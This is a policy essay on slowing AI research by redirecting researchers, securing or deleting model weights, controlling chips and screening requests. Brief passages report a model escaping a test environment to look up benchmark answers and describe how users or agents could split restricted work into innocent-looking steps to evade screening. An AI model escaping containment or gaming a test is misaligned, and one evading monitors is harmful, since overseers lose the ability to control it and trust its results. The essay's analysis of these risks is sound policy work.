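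Two other figures allow rough cross-checks. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If they meant giving up those colleagues for the same three months, the agents were worth two fifths of the human labor. If AI and human labor are substitutes, *a* = 0.4(1 − *a*), so *a* is about 0.29. METR's estimate implies that AI's share of current output would be 47 percent (0.9 divided by 1.9) if AI assistance caused the whole increase from 1 to 1.9, and 24 percent if it caused only half.

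With *a* between 0.24 and 0.47, between 39 and 58 percent of the output would remain after 80 percent of the people left. The rough agreement with Anthropic's figure is mildly reassuring, but the estimates come from different companies and measure different things. Surveys are also a weak basis for such estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report based partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how badly people judge such things.

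A better test would be to compare how much useful work a company's agents complete when people are away, such as during holidays or a team's trip to a conference, with how much they complete in an ordinary week. The companies already record agent runtime and success rates, so this would take little extra work. However, a week-long test wouldn't show how agents would do without supervision for a year, because they can keep working for a while from directions that people gave them earlier.

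### How long would the gap last?

The toy model also holds AI labor constant, but a company that lost its staff would try to increase it. With *a* at 0.26 and 80 percent of the staff gone, the AI agents would need to produce about 3.3 times as much to make up the loss. OpenAI's agent runtime per unit of human labor grew about 1.8-fold between mid-August and October. If output grew as fast as runtime, which is doubtful, the agents would make up the loss in about four months.

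A company that lost researchers could put their salaries toward AI agents, whereas a Russian institute could not use a departed weapons designer's salary to replace the designer. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. At that rate, Anthropic's average staff cost, about $450,000 a year excluding stock, would pay for roughly 190 days of use. A program that hired researchers away without a ban on the work would leave the company with fewer people but more money for agents.

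Agents may also make it easier to train replacements. Much of what a newcomer to a laboratory needs to know is local and unwritten, such as which tools fail and whom to ask about them. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding its sessions. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal. Redirection in Russia gained time because apprenticeship took five or ten years. An agent that can teach the craft at any hour might shorten apprenticeship considerably.

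A more worrying possibility is that the company might supervise its agents less. If long tasks need human intervention and most of the humans have gone, managers have to accept less output or let agents run with fewer checks. Under commercial or military pressure, some would choose fewer checks. A program that removed reviewers and left the agents at work could therefore make the research more dangerous while slowing it only a little. Some OpenAI work has already required heavy checking. In October, the company withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts after a sign error was found, and revised fourteen others the same day.

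### Is compute the real limit?

AI research also needs compute for experiments. If a company already has more good ideas than it can test, losing some of the researchers who come up with them would slow it only slightly. How tightly compute limits progress is disputed, and it affects the case for redirection as much as the share of research done by AI does.

About half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, needed less than 8 H100-equivalents, according to a study by Barnett that Scher cites. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. Measured as total computation, the figure is around 10^21 operations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval only for training runs above 10^22 operations. They put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would have cost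 around $250,000.

Scher also explains why a small experiment is often not enough. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leading Google engineers, have said that many ideas that work in small tests do badly at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations changes with the size of the training run. A researcher with eight chips could invent such a method but could not easily tell that it was worth using. Barnett's figure also leaves out the other half of the innovations, which took more compute to develop.

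OpenAI's September report called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but agent use also reached a record and the company's compute had grown, so this figure alone doesn't show which of the two contributed.

Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, disagree publicly about how much progress would speed up if staff worked faster. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it has observed from AI. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. Anthropic's estimate implies a severe compute bottleneck, while Redwood's implies a milder one.

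Redwood guesses that labor five times as fast doubles progress. If the multiplying formula also holds when labor shrinks, cutting labor to a fifth would halve progress. On Anthropic's figure, the same cut would slow progress to about 74 percent of its former pace. But if agents already do 26 percent of the work, losing 80 percent of the people would cut total labor only to 41 percent. Progress would then continue at 68 percent of its former pace on Redwood's guess and 84 percent on Anthropic's figure, so a year's progress would take about 18 or 14 months, respectively.

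These numbers are uncertain, partly because working five times as fast is worth more than having five times as many people, who get in each other's way. The formula may also fail for large staff cuts. A company short of chips has more ideas than it can test, so the first departures would barely slow it, but after enough of them it would run out of ideas worth testing, and the number of researchers would limit progress again. Even so, the dispute over compute affects how much redirecting most of the researchers could be expected to achieve. Without a compute limit, the same departures would have made a year's progress take 29 months.

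Restricting compute is also harder than removing it from one project. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing capacity for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, because researchers had found other uses for the chips. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute affected by new controls. Moving AI researchers into drug discovery would achieve less if their chips went to AI agents that were still doing AI research.

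### When would redirection buy time?

Redirecting researchers would have the largest effect if an agreement also stopped AI agents from doing restricted research, which would require controls on the models. In the toy model with substitutes and *a* at 0.26, redirecting 80 percent of the people leaves 41 percent of the output, while stopping the agents but keeping all the people leaves 74 percent. Doing both leaves 15 percent. At today's rough figures, redirecting people still reduces output more than stopping the agents does, and controls on AI make redirecting people more effective.

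Once AI's share passes about 44 percent, stopping the agents would cut output more than persuading four fifths of the researchers to leave. At *a* = 0.9, redirecting those researchers would leave 92 percent of output, while stopping the agents would leave 10 percent. Redirection alone would then delay each year of progress by about a month, and by less once growth in agents is included. If human and AI work were strong complements, redirection would achieve more, but only if it reached nearly all the people who choose the research directions.

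Limits on large clusters would also help, because a determined researcher could not check whether an idea works at scale, but small experiments would still be possible. A redirected researcher with a full-time job in medical AI could have agents work on a better training method every night, using chips that cost less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Jonathan Tucker's "moonlighting by modem" at least took up the scientist's own evenings. A civilian job therefore gives much less assurance about a researcher who has agents than about one who does not, and the program would have to check the researcher's chips and agents as well as their timesheets.

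Timing may matter more than any of the parameters. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The ISTC opened fifteen months after governments signed its founding agreement. If governments signed an agreement for a similar center for AI researchers in December 2026, and it took as long to open, it would open in March 2028.

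## Can a copyable AI model be redirected, secured or retired?

A company can redirect an AI model far more easily than a government could redirect a weapons designer. It can move the model from AI research to drug discovery without negotiating over pay. But the decision covers only the company's own copies. Anyone else who has the weights can keep using them for restricted research, and the company may not know who has them.

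Redirection in Russia relied on features of human know-how that models mostly lack:

| Feature | Weapons scientist | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trains successors slowly, a few at a time | Anyone with the file can duplicate it exactly |
| Teaching time | Five to ten years for a bomb designer | Hours to copy the file |
| Decay | Skill fades without practice, at an unknown rate | The file does not change, though newer models overtake it |
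| Location | One place at a time | Any number of places with enough chips |
| Consent | Can accept or refuse an offer | Whoever holds the file decides |

The weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fit on one ordinary disk drive. They take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours. The copy works as well as the original in any building with suitable chips, unlike the virus-growing skill that the Belgian researcher could not repeat at home.

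Getting the chips is harder than getting the file. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3 takes at least 18 of them, which would cost about $560,000 at the price given in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. That is just over the 16 H100s that the agreement would leave unmonitored. But the H200, a later Nvidia chip, computes at about the same speed and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of twelve could hold the model and stay under the limit. Smaller models need much less memory. Scher points out that some run on consumer hardware, where AI systems doing research would be much harder to detect than human researchers.

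A model keeps its abilities over time, but how quickly it loses value depends on the use. A secret project trying to build the most advanced AI would gain little from a two-year-old model. A criminal could still use the same model against any computer that nobody had patched since.

Consent matters most for redirection, because the ISTC worked by making scientists an offer. A government could also make an offer to a model's holder, such as money for not publishing the weights, but it would have to reach every holder. Holders also do not fully control what their models do. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

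### One leak out of ten

Suppose ten organizations hold the weights of a dangerous model, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping the file safe for a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Over three years it falls to 21 percent. Each organization would need to be about 99.5 percent reliable for all ten to have a 95 percent chance of keeping the file safe for one year.

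Ten scientists with the same odds would be a much smaller problem. On average one would leave every two years, and the foreign buyer would still have to build a laboratory around that person. Even after Klaus Fuchs's leak, the Soviet Union still needed four years of work to build a bomb. A single leaked model file contains everything in the other nine copies, and whoever gets it can pass it on. Keeping 95 percent of a model's copies safe might therefore achieve nothing, although a redirection program that kept 95 percent of weapons experts at home would have been a great success.

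The holders' chances of success would be correlated. If all ten used the same flawed software, they would tend to fail together, and the probability that all ten succeed would lie between 60 and 95 percent. Some holders would also be more careful than others. If nine were perfect and the tenth had a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed would be only 50 percent, so effort spent on the least careful holder would help more than effort spent on the rest.

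Having fewer holders helps most. With two holders, the chance that both succeed is about 90 percent. But two organizations would then control the most powerful AI, which many people would consider dangerous in itself.

### Securing the weights

Companies can protect weights with ordinary security measures, such as limiting access to a few employees and requiring multi-factor authentication. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping the weights inside a data center and monitoring it closely. Large files take longer to steal. If the data center's outgoing connections carried only one megabyte per second, sending out 1.4 terabytes of weights would take 16 days, which would give guards time to notice. But a data center with millions of customers has to send out data much faster than that, so a thief would have more traffic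 to hide in.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think companies should aim to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who would leak them for ideological reasons, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable governments. Trying could take years and would drive away many researchers, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers in most American AI companies.

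Scher also doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state. This is a serious gap for an agreement to restrict AI research, because one of the main potential violators is a government with a secret project. The security that Hendrycks and colleagues consider realistic would keep out terrorists but not such a government.

Guarding the file also does not protect the methods used to make it. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. An AI researcher could plausibly rebuild a training method from memory, as Gernot Zippe did with his centrifuge.

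### Not releasing the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can sell access to the model over the internet and still refuse requests, close accounts and improve its safeguards. If it publishes the weights, other people can undo the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use the model.

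Withholding weights works only if every developer with a model of similar quality does it. Not all of them currently do, and the delay before a similar model becomes available to everyone is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding when a publicly sold closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

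The lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release, so the present gap is not unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organization that favors open models, puts the lag at about four months.

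The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

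A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

These lags start when a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the time between the first such model and a downloadable equivalent is probably longer. Even a year would be much shorter than the five or ten years it took to train a bomb designer. Companies and governments can use that time to patch software, but they would hardly have time to negotiate an agreement.

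A general ban on releasing weights would hinder useful work. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In July, Forkast reported that China's commerce ministry was consulting companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, about restricting foreign access to model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a narrower international ban on releasing models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. This would not affect the speech and cassava models, but governments would have to agree on how to test for the thresholds and trust one another to apply them.

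### Does distillation explain the short lag?

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, other developers can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Foreign students picked up weapons-related skills from Russian teachers in a somewhat similar way, but a model can answer millions of questions, far more than a teacher could.

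It is unclear how much distillation explains why open-weight models lag by so little. If it is the main reason, companies could lengthen the lag by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious bulk use. These checks would achieve little if open-weight developers would have caught up mostly on their own.

Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence. It came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but did much worse at hacking. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never reached the most serious stage of an attack, at which the attacker can run any code, while the best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The Decoder's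 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. That is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, so their models' answers would include few examples of hacking.

But the test results don't settle the question, because a company that had concentrated on popular benchmarks might get the same pattern. Kimi K3's successor also became much better at hacking within three months, which Moonshot attributes to its own further training.

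### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and, unusually, published a comparison. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further, although nobody had intended this. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces its successes. For the public release, it removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

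Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The removals doubled the failure rate, but the released model still did far better than Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent.

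Much of the skill evidently comes from knowing how to program, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Like the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, the model could get far on general training. Moonshot ran the test itself, but outside evidence also suggests that the model remained capable. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, and the two did about equally well. People who download a model can also train it further, including on the kind of material the developer left out.

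Moonshot argues that its release did not advance what attackers could do, because closed models that were better at hacking had already been on sale for at least three months. It also says open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The first argument is somewhat persuasive for a single release. But if it were applied to every release, it would allow open-weight models to become as dangerous as closed ones three months after them.

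Scher mentions a much stricter version for models that could automate AI research. An agreement might cap programming at 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research. This might work better, but companies would resist it because programming is one of the main things customers pay for. A low test score would also be weak evidence, because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

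### Allowing chips to run only approved models

Chip makers could build chips that check a model's identity before running it. Scher considers both a list of permitted models and a list of banned ones. He thinks one reason to prefer a list of permitted models is that it is hard to rule out that a given model can do restricted research. Another weakness of a list of banned models is that even a slight change to the weights produces a different file.

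Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could also need a digital license that must be renewed regularly. A chip whose license lapsed would stop working, much like a stolen phone that its maker has disabled. This would give governments some control over chips even after they had been smuggled abroad.

The technology is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that security features inside chips could reveal the most about what the chips are doing. But these features pose unsolved technical problems, and governments might have to replace insecure chips. Devices attached from outside would suit existing chips better, but some have yet to be invented. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around both kinds until researchers make substantial progress. The closest precedent Scher can find is the copy protection on films and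 music, which has a poor record.

Even a perfect system would cover only the chips that have it. Baker and colleagues deal with activities that use thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model or serving it to the public. The system would not cover someone with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 and a dozen older chips.

A cruder restriction might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart describe closely connecting a group of, for example, 128 chips while allowing very little data in or out of the group. The chips could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently work with chips outside the group on a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors with physical access. It would slow the creation of new models, but existing models could still do research.

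### Screening requests for restricted research

Companies that run models for customers can monitor what the models do. Software would check users' requests, the model's tool use and its answers, and flag anything that looked like restricted research. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything.

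Users can disguise what they want, and so could an AI agent. AI research is mostly ordinary programming, so someone could split a forbidden project into steps that each look innocent. Screening works only on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Scher therefore thinks screening would give high confidence only if nearly all the relevant clusters were monitored.

Developers could also train AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A model that refuses is the nearest equivalent of the Russian biologists who turned down Iranian offers, though a trained refusal disappears if somebody retrains the model. Scher and Thiergart think designing systems to follow such principles is probably feasible for current AI after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable systems.

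Scher notes that intensive monitoring of this kind raises fewer moral and legal objections when it applies to AI systems than when it applies to people. A government that gave researchers polygraph tests or restricted their travel would face lawsuits and public opposition. Nobody needs an AI agent's permission to read its working notes, and it has no personal travel to restrict.

The advantage is smaller when the agent is working for a member of the public. Reading the model's side of a conversation means reading the person's side too, and people ask chatbots about their health and their politics. Automated screening that passes on only suspected violations would reduce the intrusion. But a government could add other topics to the search, and Scher lists political repression among the risks. These objections are weakest for agents doing research inside a declared AI company, where monitoring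 could also reveal the most about restricted research.

### Deleting models

When AI companies retire a model, they usually stop offering it to customers but keep the file. An agreement could require them to delete it. If the model had never left one company's data centers, inspectors could examine access records, watch staff erase the copies and check the backups, but they could not prove that no employee had a copy at home. For a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download, only people willing to cooperate would delete their copies.

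Deleting the weights also leaves the training data and code, which the company could use to train a similar model. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed to about a third of the previous year's amount, rebuilding the model two years later would take about a ninth of the original computing. Deletion would therefore delay a similar model for much longer if governments also restricted chips and research.

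### Are chips and weights like uranium and warheads?

The Nunn-Lugar program spent far more on weapons and materials than on scientists, and some people think AI policy should do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and they cite Nunn-Lugar as a precedent. The United States helped Russia guard its uranium because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. They argue that, by the same reasoning, Washington could urge China to track its AI chips.

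Under their plan, sellers would need a license listing each chip and its buyer. Inspectors would visit data centers, cameras with tamper-evident seals would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would supervise the disposal of old ones. Unlike uranium, chips could also report their approximate location, by measuring how long signals took to arrive from several known points. This would usually be accurate enough to identify the country.

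Chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter most for such a plan. Few companies can make the best ones, buyers cannot copy them, and each one has a physical location. An agreement is also easier because most of them are in two countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so an agreement between the two would cover about four fifths of it.

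The comparison is weaker for model weights. Once Ukraine had sent its warheads to Russia, it no longer had them, and both governments could count them. A company that hands over a file of weights may still have a copy, and nobody can reliably count the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare published weights to a published recipe for a biological weapon, which people can exploit indefinitely. That is a better comparison than a warhead, but Aum Shinrikyo and several governments struggled with the practical work even with a recipe. Running a downloaded model also takes some technical skill, but much less than growing anthrax.

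Copying also weakens the argument for guarding chips. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the computing used to train a model predicts its test scores with a correlation above 95 percent, and conclude that keeping chips from hostile groups would greatly limit what those groups can do. This is true if a group has to train its own model. A group that downloads one benefits from computing that somebody else paid for and needs only enough chips to run the model. It may not need to own those chips, because it can rent them from a company in another country.

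Experts also disagree about how easily chips can be hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, while Scher and Thiergart think detection may be difficult and prefer to track chips from the factory. In his 2026 paper, Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge for a ban on research. The disagreement is partly about size, because a few dozen chips fit in a back room, while a site with a hundred thousand needs its own power supply and cooling plant.

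Tracking chips from the factory is more reliable for new chips than for old ones, so it matters how soon governments start. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If that continues, the world will install about as much in the next nine months as in all the years before. The Soviet uranium stock was badly recorded, but it was not growing nearly that fast while Russia and the United States worked out how to guard it.
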